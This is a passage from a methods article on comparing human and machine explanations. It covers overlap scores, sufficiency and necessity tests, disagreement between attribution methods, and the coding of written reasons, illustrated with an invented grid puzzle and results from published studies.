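The score also depends on how researchers combine several people's marks into one reference. In the electron-diffraction study, the models scored 0.48 to 0.49 against the pixels that both independent observers had marked, and 0.34 to 0.37 against the pixels that either had marked. In the invented grid, keeping only the cells that everyone marked leaves nothing, because no cell appears in all three people's marks. A majority vote leaves only (6,1), which two of the three people marked. This is Person C's repair, so it becomes the human explanation even though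 two of the three people gave a different one. Scoring the machine against each person separately and then averaging the scores is safer.

### Repeated measures

Ten people who each mark 20 grids produce 200 marks, but the marks are not independent. Someone who likes to mark consequences will do so on every grid, and a confusing grid will lower everyone's score. If scores from the same person correlate at 0.2, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 42 independent marks. Correcting for grids reduces that number further. Scores for pairs of people need even more care, because each person belongs to nine of the 45 pairs on every grid.

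A mixed model handles both kinds of dependence by splitting each score into an overall average, an effect of the person, an effect of the item and a remainder. Müller and colleagues would have needed individual maps for this, which they could not get from their eye data. For scores between pairs of people, it's simpler to resample whole participants and whole grids many times and see how much the average varies.

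Small studies can also use a rougher method. For each grid, researchers subtract the average human–human score from the average machine–human score, then test whether the differences are consistently above or below zero. This test gives some evidence about new grids but none about new people, which is a real limitation when all the participants are doctoral students from one department.

The machine can also produce repeated measures. mDASPAR splits blocks partly at random, so its score on a grid should be an average over its runs. Using only the best run would overstate its agreement with people, as would keeping only the participant who agreed with it most.

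### Problems with several valid reasons

All these scores assume that there is one right place to mark. For puzzles, one can check this assumption by using logic to list the valid reasons.

A set of constraints is unsatisfiable if nothing can meet all of them at once. A minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS, is an unsatisfiable subset that becomes satisfiable if any one of its constraints is removed. A puzzle can have several MUSes of different sizes, so a MUS is not necessarily the smallest unsatisfiable subset.

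Suppose each cell's content in the invented grid is a constraint, such as "(6,1) is an obstacle" or "(7,1) is free", and the rules and the starting cell are given. There are then exactly four minimal unsatisfiable subsets, each made up of the four sealing obstacles and one of the four free cells in the corner. Person A marked the obstacles and Person B marked the free cells, so their IoU is 0 even though they marked two parts of the same reason.

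Some grids contain reasons that really are separate. If we add obstacles at (1,7) and (2,8), they cut off the free cell at (1,8), in the top-right corner. Someone who marks these two obstacles shares nothing with the machine, which is still looking at the bottom left, but each has found a good reason. Scoring every mark against every valid reason and keeping the best result is fairer to both:

best match = highest IoU(mark, R) over all valid reasons R.

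Here the machine gets 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 for the bottom-left reason, and the person gets 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 for the top-right one. A study should report separately whether they chose the same reason and whether either reason is any good. Random marks have to be scored the same way, because picking the best of several scores raises the chance level. The method still penalizes a careful participant who marks both barriers, giving them 0.57, while Person A gets 0.8 for marking one. Recording the recall for each reason as well helps, because it shows that this participant covered most of both.

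Espasa, Gent and colleagues (2021) compared such subsets with human reasoning in *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles*. Their program, Demystify, works on puzzles that do have a solution. To explain why a cell must contain a 6, it adds the assumption that the cell doesn't contain a 6, which makes the puzzle unsolvable, and then looks for a small MUS. The team took solving steps from published guides to Sudoku, Kakuro and other puzzles, and counted a match if the program's subset used the same constraints as the guide's step.

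The program matched an average of 89 per cent of the steps in each guide, but this average gives a guide with two steps the same weight as one with 29. Across all the guides in the published table, it matched 123 of 160 steps, or 77 per cent (one row seems to have its two numbers swapped, so I read it as 11 of 14). Most of the misses were in classic Sudoku, where the program matched 20 of 29 basic and tough techniques and 12 of the 29 hardest. The article's text lists Kakuro and Skyscrapers among the puzzles with a perfect match, but the table shows 7 of 11 steps for one Kakuro guide and 12 of 14 for Skyscrapers.

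In many of the Sudoku mismatches, the program had found another recognised technique for the same deduction, sometimes one that other guides consider easier. These correct explanations counted as failures because the scoring used a single reference rather than every valid reason.

The list of valid reasons depends on how someone has divided the rules into constraints, so logical explanations have the same resolution problem as spatial ones. If Espasa and colleagues had treated "all nine cells in this row differ" as a single constraint, easy and hard techniques that use one row would all have had a subset of size 1. They instead split it into statements about pairs of cells, and found that a technique most players consider easy now needed a very large subset. So they added a constraint that each number must appear somewhere in the row.

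An explanation can also match a guide without matching how players solve the puzzle. Lynch, Jefferson and Hinrichs (2020), in *Considering the Person in the Puzzle*, watched 31 people solve Sudokus. One puzzle was supposed to have a single cell where a solver could begin, but only 1 of the 21 people who tried it began there.

People don't necessarily prefer the smallest explanation, either. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) show two explanations for the same Sudoku cell. One uses four known numbers and three rules, and the other uses eight known numbers and one rule. The second is longer, but they consider it easier to follow. They had 30 participants choose between pairs of explanations and learned each person's preferences from the choices. After 30 choices, participants preferred the explanation selected using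 their learned preferences to the smallest one in 70.7 per cent of cases. After ten choices, they still preferred the smallest one more often. A study that scored explanations only against the smallest one would have given lower scores to explanations that people like better.

Studies should therefore report overlap scores alongside a code for the kind of reason each mark expresses. For the grids, the codes could be barrier, cut-off area, repair and unclear. Two people who haven't seen the machine's marks assign the codes independently, and kappa measures how well they agree. Person A's mark is a barrier, Person B's is a cut-off area and Person C's is probably a repair, though a single obstacle could also be an unfinished barrier. The study can then separately report how often people gave the machine's kind of reason and, among those who did, how closely the marked places matched, whereas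 an average IoU of 0.21 mixes the two.

### When attribution methods disagree

For a neural network, the machine explanation is just as unsettled as the human one, because different attribution methods can produce different maps for the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed. In a later survey, 86 per cent of the responses about how to resolve these disagreements amounted to either a rule of thumb, such as relying on a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

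The team also compared six methods directly. In one test, a network predicted from seven facts about a defendant whether the risk-scoring program COMPAS had rated them high or low risk. The methods agreed more on which five facts mattered most than on the order of those facts. The overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two random choices of five facts out of seven share 3.6 on average, a score of 0.71, and can't share fewer than three. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position.

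On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both worked with large pre-cut segments, was 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the size of the units caused the difference. They may well be right, but the two comparisons also involved different methods, so the results don't establish that.

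*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many such disagreements to choices built into the methods, above all how they define a feature's absence and what they compare the input with. In the invented grid, removing any one of the four sealing obstacles makes the puzzle solvable, so a method that removes details one at a time rates all four as decisive. Adding any one of them to an empty grid changes nothing, so a method that starts from the empty grid gives them no credit. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, averages each obstacle's effect over every order of adding them and gives each of the four a quarter of the credit. The three methods answer different questions, and each result is correct for its own question. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise attributes misreadings of these maps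 to the choice of starting point and to how people display the maps.

Explanations can differ even when they come from the same method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that SHAP can give several explanations of one prediction. In some comparisons, the three top-ranked features changed even though a measure of distance between the weights showed practically no instability. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models and found that models which agreed on their predictions still differed in their attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them differently, and no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

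*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats low overlap between two models' maps as evidence that the models rely on different features, but not as conclusive evidence that their mechanisms differ. High overlap between explanation methods also proves little, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train a model so that the methods agree about it.

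A study that compares people with a neural network should therefore use at least two attribution methods, chosen in advance. It should apply them to the same output, with the same units and starting point wherever the methods allow it. It should report how much people's marks overlap with each map and how much the maps overlap with each other. The inequality for human marks also applies to maps, so if two maps of one output have an IoU of 0.2, no person's mark can have an average IoU above 0.6 with the two. A low score may then reflect a disagreement between the methods that participants could not have resolved.

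## Testing whether the marked details are enough

Two marks can overlap perfectly and both miss the reason for the result. To find out whether a mark contains the reason, researchers change the problem and check whether the result changes. In a sufficiency test, they keep the marked details and vary everything else, and in a necessity test they do the reverse. The TU Wien team ran a sufficiency test when it gave people's marks back to the solver.

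### Both tests on the invented grid

Person A marked the four obstacles that seal the corner, but left unsaid that the agent starts outside the corner and that the corner contains a free cell. Given those two facts, the marked obstacles are sufficient, because the puzzle stays unsolvable however we add or remove obstacles elsewhere. Each of the four is also necessary, because removing any one lets the agent in.

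Person C's single obstacle is necessary for the same reason, but it is not sufficient, because the agent would walk around (6,1) if it were the only obstacle. Person B's four free cells are neither sufficient nor necessary. The agent could reach all of them on a grid without obstacles, and turning one of them into an obstacle still leaves three cells out of reach.

| Mark | Sufficient? | Marked cells that are necessary | Solvable if all marked cells change at once? |
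|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Yes | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Person B | No | 0 of 4 | Yes |
| Person C | No | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Machine | Yes | 4 of 8 | Yes |

In the last column, every marked obstacle becomes free and every marked free cell becomes an obstacle. Even Person B's mark passes, because filling the whole corner leaves no free cell there to reach. Tests of learned models usually hide the whole mark at once, so they resemble this column more than the one before it. A mark that passes contains something the result depends on, but it may also contain details that make no difference.

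The outcome of a sufficiency test also depends on what replaces the unmarked details. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes a fixed filling, random values, and the worst case within a set range. With a fixed filling, Person B's mark fails if every unmarked cell is free, but passes if every unmarked cell except the start is an obstacle, because the four free cells are then walled in. With random values that give each unmarked cell an even chance of being an obstacle, nearly any mark passes, because almost every grid has a free cell that the agent can't reach. Only the worst case, taken over all possible grids, matches the strict definition of sufficiency.

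### Showing or hiding part of a text

Learned models give probabilities, so researchers measure how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use these two scores:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(unmarked words only))

Comprehensiveness tests whether the marked words, taken together, are necessary. If a model is 90 per cent sure of its answer with the full text, 80 per cent sure with only the marked words, and 70 per cent sure with only the unmarked words, sufficiency is 0.9 and comprehensiveness is 0.2.

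The sufficiency score of 0.9 is less impressive if the model is 50 per cent sure of the same answer when given no text, because marking nothing would then score 0.6. Carton and colleagues rescale sufficiency so that marking nothing scores 0, which gives (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. They divide comprehensiveness by the drop in the model's confidence when all the text is removed, here 0.4, which gives 0.5. The rescaling mattered for a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators had marked personal attacks. Harmless comments had few marks or none, but the model classified comments as harmless by default, so even marking nothing appeared perfectly sufficient.

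Carton and colleagues tested human marks from six datasets on four types of model and found that the marks were often insufficient. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler.

A low sufficiency score can result from what the person left unmarked or from what the model has not learned. One annotator, checking the claim that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997, did not mark the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. The annotator presumably thought the title too obvious to mark, which would make this a case of implicit abstraction. In another example, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying" to show that two sentences contradict each other. This is a good reason, but sufficiency was only 0.002 because the model had not learned that the two words conflict.

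Necessity tests work poorly when a text repeats evidence. One Wikipedia comment contained two insults, and the annotator marked only one. Hiding the marked insult hardly changed the model's prediction (comprehensiveness was 0.001) because the other insult was still visible.

To see how marked words work together, Carton and colleagues removed more and more of them at random. Marks in film reviews lost sufficiency slowly because several words expressed the same opinion, while marks in fact-checking and reading-comprehension texts lost it quickly. Person A's mark would be an extreme case, since it stops being sufficient once any one obstacle is missing. Sun has extended both tests to links between words. The 2026 version shows or hides pairs of words or phrases, adding one pair at a time.

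*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) questions what sufficiency scores measure. The study tested human marks on four small language models. For one film review, a model was more confident of the correct, positive label when it saw only the marked words, "the greatest family-oriented", than when it saw the whole text. The unmarked words had lowered its confidence in that label, so the score partly reflects words that nobody marked.

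Kamp and colleagues also compared the texts where removing the unmarked words lowered the probability of the correct label most with those where it lowered it least. Most of the models made more correct predictions on the full texts in the first group. This is partly because a probability that starts at 0.1 can't fall by more than 0.1. A small fall, which counts as a good sufficiency score, may therefore only mean that the model was already wrong.

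### Photographs cut down to 5 per cent

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller and colleagues gave the same partly hidden photographs to people and to a network. They took the 60 photographs from their earlier comparison of gaze and drawing and blacked out all but 5 per cent of each. The visible part, or segment, was chosen using the places where 25 people had deliberately looked, the areas those people had outlined, Grad-CAM, or XRAI. XRAI divides an image into regions and ranks them by how strongly their pixels influenced the network. The researchers applied both attribution methods to ResNet-152, the network from the earlier study.

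In the first experiment, 24 participants read a category name for one second, then saw a segment and pressed a key to say whether they matched. Half of the names were wrong. A wrong name could be any of the other five categories, so people could often reject it without recognising the segment. For example, they could tell that a dark square was not part of a desert without knowing whether it was a computer monitor.

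The second experiment, with 24 new participants, made the task harder by taking the wrong name from the same type of image. For example, a desert segment might follow the words "wheat field". In the third experiment, 32 of the participants saw every segment with its correct name and rated how well it depicted the category, from 1 to 10. ResNet-152 also classified the same segments, choosing among 365 categories.

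| Image type | Source of segment | Human errors, first experiment | Human errors, second experiment | Human rating | Network: correct category in its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Gaze | 3.1% | 4.0% | 9.4 | 35% |
| | Drawing | 4.2% | 4.2% | 9.7 | 80% |
| | Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 15.0% | 6.7 | 30% |
| | XRAI | 9.2% | 7.5% | 8.6 | 50% |
| Indoor scenes | Gaze | 4.9% | 6.2% | 7.0 | 0% |
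| | Drawing | 4.9% | 9.0% | 6.8 | 0% |
| | Grad-CAM | 5.4% | 6.0% | 7.2 | 0% |
| | XRAI | 12.5% | 16.2% | 4.5 | 0% |
| Landscapes | Gaze | 10.0% | 12.9% | 7.2 | 5% |
| | Drawing | 12.1% | 10.4% | 7.0 | 15% |
| | Grad-CAM | 11.3% | 15.0% | 7.0 | 15% |
| | XRAI | 17.9% | 19.4% | 5.7 | 0% |

The human and network figures are not on the same scale. People would be wrong 50 per cent of the time if they guessed, while a guessing network would have the correct category in its top five about 1 per cent of the time.

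Overall, people did better with human-made segments than with machine-made ones. In the second experiment, error rates were about 8 per cent with segments from either gaze or drawing, 12 per cent with Grad-CAM and 14 per cent with XRAI. Of the two attribution methods, Grad-CAM was as good as the human sources for indoor scenes but poor for objects, while XRAI was as good as them for objects but poor for indoor scenes. Response times followed a similar pattern. In indoor scenes, people took about 1.3 seconds with XRAI and about 1 second with each of the other sources.

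The machine-made segments that worked better for people largely worked better for the network too, probably because the worse ones lacked the part of the image that both needed. Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the top, which best distinguishes the two. XRAI tended to select areas with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair or a tree in a wheat field, which gave little indication of what the whole image showed.

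The evidence for this agreement is weak, though, because each network percentage in the table comes from only 20 photographs. In landscapes, Grad-CAM leads XRAI by three photographs to none. The network recognised no indoor scenes from any source, so the sources can't be compared on those.

With human-made segments, people did about equally well whether the segments came from gaze or drawing, but for objects the network scored 80 per cent with drawing and 35 per cent with gaze. Müller and colleagues suspect that the shape of the segments caused this gap. Gaze segments are often scattered round blobs with sharp black borders, and these may confuse a network while people ignore them. The team has not tested this, but suggests displaying the attribution maps as similar blobs, or fading the picture out gradually, to see whether the network's scores change.

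The content of the segments may also explain some of the difference, because the gaze and drawing areas for objects overlapped by only 0.60 in the team's earlier study. The network may have needed some of the other 40 per cent, even if people did not.

People's drawings also worked better for the network than the attribution maps meant to explain it. An attribution map shows which areas had the most influence when the whole image was visible, and these areas may not be enough when everything else is black.

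The 5 per cent limit also affected the ranking. When the team showed the network more of the indoor scenes, XRAI became the best source, with scores of about 90 per cent for segments covering more than 30 per cent of the image. People had found XRAI the worst source for these scenes, but the team had tested people only at the 5 per cent limit.

### Uncovering a photograph piece by piece

Researchers can avoid choosing a fixed size by revealing an image gradually. In the second stage of their 2019 study, Zhang and colleagues had 309 new crowd workers guess what a photograph showed as its segments appeared one at a time, starting with the most important. The order came from the first group of workers or from one of three networks. Workers could make three guesses after each segment, and those who needed the fewest segments earned a bonus.

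| Who chose the order | Average segments needed, easy images | Average segments needed, difficult images | Images recognised within five segments | Images recognised in total (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.6 | 14.6 | 33 | 217 |
| Inception-ResNet | 8.7 | 14.3 | 62 | 222 |
| Inception | 10.7 | 15.5 | 21 | 236 |
| VGG | 13.1 | 15.8 | 16 | 244 |

Müller and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people need fewer machine-chosen segments than human-chosen ones, but this was true of only one network, Inception-ResNet, and the difference was small. For difficult images, the median was lower for the human order, at 13.9 segments against 15.0. The averages also appear to cover only the images that workers recognised, which were not the same for every order. VGG's order may look slow partly because workers eventually recognised more images with it.

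Still, Inception-ResNet's order clearly gave workers a better start. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to context, which the first group of workers mostly left out. Several pieces of a kimono can look like any patterned cloth, but a face or hand beside them shows that somebody is wearing it. The most important pieces also don't necessarily make the best small set, because they may all provide the same information.

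Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not tell the first group that anyone would have to guess from their choices, because they wanted to know what people considered important for recognising the object themselves. The drawings in the study by Müller and colleagues included plenty of the surroundings, which may be why people did so well with them. Whether the details people mark are enough therefore depends partly on the task they are given.

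Some researchers look for the point at which a detail becomes necessary. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise them. The last crop or blur lowered the share of people who recognised the object by 0.71 on average, but lowered recognition by computer-vision programs by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use visual features that the programs lacked.

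But the researchers had chosen the crops at the limit of human recognition. When other researchers later chose crops at a network's limit, recognition dropped by a fairly large amount for the network and a small amount for people. A fair comparison has to find the limit separately for people and for the network.

### Fragments that only a machine can use

A model can sometimes classify an image from a fragment that is meaningless to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) hid pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence. They stopped when 5 per cent remained, or about 50 pixels in the tiny photographs they used from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories.

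The network ResNet18 classified 95.2 per cent of the full images correctly and 94.8 per cent of the fragments. Four people who saw such fragments got 19.2 per cent right, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. In larger photographs, another network could classify with at least 90 per cent confidence from about 9 per cent of the image, on average. The fragment for a pizza showed mostly the shape of the plate and the table behind it, and the fragment for a traffic light showed sky.

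The fragments were not even sufficient for other networks. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, recognised only 25.8 per cent of the fragments selected for the first. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) also found limited transfer between models. It selected the part of an image that most helped one vision-language model answer a question, then gave that part to another model. On average, it was 0.44 times as useful to the second model as the part that helped that model most. A claim that a human mark is sufficient for "the machine" should therefore specify the model.

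Legal extracts show a similar gap. Namazov and colleagues asked a legal expert to read only the extracted passages from ten human rights cases and judge whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to reach it. One extraction method, MaRC, had done well in the tests on the model, with rescaled scores of 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random extracts. But the expert found that MaRC's passages met neither condition in seven of the ten cases. Passages from the other method, ISR, met neither in nine.

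Many of MaRC's extracts were broken snippets such as "stated that, based". A second expert had selected whole paragraphs, which were far more sufficient despite containing fewer words overall. With one judge and ten cases, the exact proportions are uncertain. MaRC searches directly for short extracts that satisfy both tests on the model, so its high scores on those tests are not surprising.

### Partly hidden inputs are unfamiliar

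The main objection to these tests is that the model was never trained on inputs with most of their content missing. If it fails, the visible part may be insufficient, or the blacked-out area may have caused the error. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that black pixels make image classifiers more likely to predict unrelated categories and interfere with their use of the parts still visible. In a medical example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), covering unimportant areas of a scan made a model more likely to answer "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

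A puzzle solver doesn't have this problem, because it applies the same rules to every grid. People are also used to seeing things that are partly covered. The objection therefore applies mainly to learned models, and it makes them hard to compare directly with people.

One control is to compare the marked part with a random part of the same size. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5 per cent of the pixels, ResNet18's accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, no better than guessing. The random fragments were just as incomplete as the selected ones, so the selected pixels must have contained something the network could use. This control is weaker if the marked and random parts differ in shape, as drawings and gaze blobs differ from randomly chosen pixels. Moving the marked shape to another part of the image would be fairer.

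Another reply is to train a new model on partly hidden inputs, so that it is familiar with them. Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on the selected fragments, and these reached 95.0 per cent accuracy, against 51.3 per cent for networks trained on random pixels. Carton and colleagues did the same with human-marked words. In four of the six datasets, the retrained model was more accurate on the marked words than the original model, and in three of these it also beat a model that used the full text.

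Retraining shows that the marks contain useful information, but not that the original model used it. The choice of what to mark may also reveal the answer. In one of Carton and colleagues' datasets, annotators marked nearly 40 per cent of the words when one sentence followed from another, but only 16 per cent when the two were logically unrelated. A new model could learn to predict the answer from how much text it is given. The image fragments in Carter and colleagues' study raise the same concern, because a network selected the pixels after processing the whole image.

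A third option is to hide parts of the input less abruptly. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that leaving patches out, instead of blackening them, greatly reduces the bias. For text, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a "soft" test that randomly keeps some of the numbers representing each word, and keeps more of them for more important words. This adds little for one person's marks, because if every word is either marked or unmarked, the soft test keeps all of some words and none of the others, as the ordinary test does. Researchers could get the degrees of importance it needs by combining several people's marks.

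Kamp and colleagues found that deleting the unmarked words gave similar scores to replacing them with placeholders. This suggests the exact method of hiding words matters little, but both leave the model with broken sentences.

The choice between these replies can change which explanation method scores best. In the court cases, MaRC had the best rescaled scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. When Namazov and colleagues removed the most important words and retrained the model, ISR did better than MaRC, and a simple method based on the model's attention weights did better than both. A study that tests human marks on a model should therefore report results for both the original model and a retrained one, along with scores for an empty input and for a mark of the same shape placed elsewhere.

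## Comparing explanations given in words

A sentence can express what a mark leaves out, for example that Person A's four obstacles form a closed barrier with the agent outside it. When people and machines explain in sentences, researchers compare the reasons they give, such as "these obstacles seal the corner", instead of cells or highlighted words.

A sentence can also be false, which a mark cannot. Marking the harmless obstacle at (2,5) only singles out a useless detail, but a person who writes that this obstacle keeps the agent out of the corner is wrong, and running a solver without the obstacle can prove it.

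Shared reasons are harder to count than shared cells because two people can give the same reason in very different words. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes annotators who explained how pairs of texts were related. One wrote long explanations that referred to the "context" and the "statement", while another wrote fragments such as "irrelevant" or "no info about". A score based on similar wording would rate their explanations as very different even when they agreed, so someone has to read the answers and decide which reasons are the same.

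### Turning answers into codes

Researchers first split each answer into claims that contain one reason each. For example, "The agent can't reach the corner because obstacles surround it, and removing (6,1) would fix that" contains three claims. Splitting shows when one answer makes more claims than the other, which matters because an answer with ten claims will probably include whatever reason a person gave.

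To compare written explanations, researchers write a codebook that lists each kind of reason with a definition and an example. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and AI models gave written reasons for judging whether an image was real or AI-generated. The researchers started with ten categories and added three after reading a pilot sample of 200 reasons. One of the new categories was for answers that said only that nothing looked artificial. The researchers also recorded whether each reason mentioned a detail that someone could check in the image.

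A codebook needs a category for answers that give no reason. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), which sorted 2,744 written explanations, included one so that coders would not force empty answers into other categories. The category matters even more when comparing people with machines. In the image study, people wrote a reason in only 58 per cent of trials, whereas the models wrote one in all but one of 5,600 responses.

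As with marks, two people should then code the answers independently, without knowing who wrote them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, similarly hid each participant's choice of adviser from its coders by shuffling 95 written answers, giving them neutral labels, and keeping the choices in a separate file.

It is harder to hide who wrote an explanation when some come from a machine, because the style reveals the source. In *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026), people and eight models explained the same video clips. Even after the researchers removed the words about each clip's subject, a simple classifier could tell human from model explanations with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The models described what the clip showed and used words like "scene" and "screen" more often, while people wrote down the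 inference that made sense of the clip and used more words like "because", "instead" and "deliberately". To hide such differences from the coders, someone else could first rewrite every claim in the same plain form.

The study should report the coders' agreement for each code separately. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, kappa was 0.96 over all codes together but only 0.67 for the code "general quality". All three coders in that study were language models, and one of them had also written the codebook. The 0.96 therefore shows that the models agreed with one another, but not that people would have coded the answers the same way.

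A study that uses a language model as a coder should have people code a sample of the same answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a suitable test, which checks whether a new coder disagrees with the members of a human panel more than they disagree with one another. If not, the new coder is as good as another panel member. The paper applied the test to experts who had coded texts for earlier studies. The model also shouldn't belong to the same family as the models whose answers it codes, since it may favour their phrasing. The researchers in the image study chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this reason.

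### The invented grid in words

Suppose the three people and the machine had each written a sentence about the invented grid. These sentences are invented too, because we can't tell from the marks what they would have written.

| Who | Sentence | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | "The obstacles at (6,1), (6,2), (7,3) and (8,3) close off the corner, and the agent starts outside it." | barrier, starting point |
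| Person B | "The agent can't get to the four cells in the corner because there are obstacles around them." | cut-off area, barrier |
| Person C | "If you took away the obstacle at (6,1), the agent could get into the corner." | repair |
| Machine | "The four cells at the bottom left are out of reach because obstacles block every path to them." | cut-off area, barrier |

We can calculate the IoU of these codes, as we did for cells. Person B's mark had no cells in common with the machine's, but their sentences have the same two codes, so their IoU is 1. The IoU for Person A and Person B rises from 0 to 0.33. Person C's mark overlapped with Person A's and the machine's, but Person C's sentence shares no codes with anyone else's.

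The codes leave out location, however. In the version of the grid with a second sealed corner at the top right, two explanations could cite different walls and both be coded "barrier". A study should therefore also record which cells each claim refers to.

Suppose a second coder also gives Person C the code "barrier", because the sentence implies that the obstacle is in the way. With four answers and four codes, the coders make 16 yes-or-no decisions each and agree on 15. Overall kappa is 0.88, which looks excellent, but kappa for "barrier" alone is 0. The second coder assigned that code to all four answers, so the coders' agreement on three of them is no better than chance. Four answers are too few for a real study, but they show how a high overall kappa can hide a code that the coders understand differently. The coders could add a rule to the codebook, such as "code only what the answer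 states, not what it implies", and test it on new answers.

### The rules behind abstract grid puzzles

The most direct comparison of written reasons uses puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles test simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the rule and the resulting grid in each of 480 tasks, then compared the models' rules with rules people had written for an earlier study.

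The team classed each rule as intended by the puzzle's designers, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear. A person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", which is the intended rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fits the examples only by coincidence. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the examples.

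The table shows the rules that came with correct grids. The models received the grids as tables of numbers and could run Python code.

| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids, out of all tasks | 73% | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Of these: intended rule | 74.0% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Unintended rule that fits | 3.2% | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% |
| Wrong rule | 4.1% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
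| Unclear or missing rule | 18.8% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

About 27 per cent of correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that people focus on the intended ideas considerably more often than models do.

This depends on what the unclear human rules meant. If we leave them out, the human figure rises only to 9 per cent. If they were all unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, it would be 26 per cent, about the same as for o3. A follow-up question to the participants would have clarified the rules.

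People saw coloured pictures, while the models saw a number for each colour, so only the models could use a shortcut based on the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the numerical version. They reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in models relied on scores from this same version.

When the models received pictures instead, their grids became much less accurate than their rules. o3 produced a correct grid for 29 per cent of the tasks but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. For Gemini, the figures were 6 and 24 per cent. The written rules showed that the models had often recognised the idea but failed to draw the result, which could not be seen from the grids alone.

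One member of the team classified each rule and another reviewed the decision, so the two judgements were not independent. In a separate check, four people independently coded 192 rules, with an average agreement of 85 per cent and an average kappa of 0.70. Coders could often have guessed whether a person or a model wrote a rule, because the models wrote about cells, rows and values while people wrote about shapes and objects.

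A model's stated rule also varies between attempts. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, and the rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases.

The three models date from 2025, and the team did not code rules from newer ones. But it tested whether GPT-5.2 depended on the numbers by replacing each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "@" in two related sets of puzzles. Accuracy fell from 77–81 per cent to 63–67 per cent on the easier set, and from about 23 per cent to 13–17 per cent on the harder one. The symbols carry the same information, so a solver that relied only on shapes and positions should have done equally well. Accuracy may also have fallen because the symbols are harder for the model to read as a grid.

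Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind and tested newer models with freely available weights. Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63 per cent of its grids correct, followed by Gemma 4 31B with 58 per cent. The models' internal representations grouped puzzles more by operation, such as recolouring or moving, than by ideas such as "inside and outside". This is consistent with the earlier finding that models miss some intended ideas. But Mondorf and colleagues did not sort stated rules or compare them with people's, so their study is not a replication.

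### Words that models name and words that people select

A simpler way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it which words in a text decided its answer. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, did this with four small models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). Each model classified a text and, if it was right, named the words behind its answer. They then used kappa to measure the agreement between these words and the ones people had selected.

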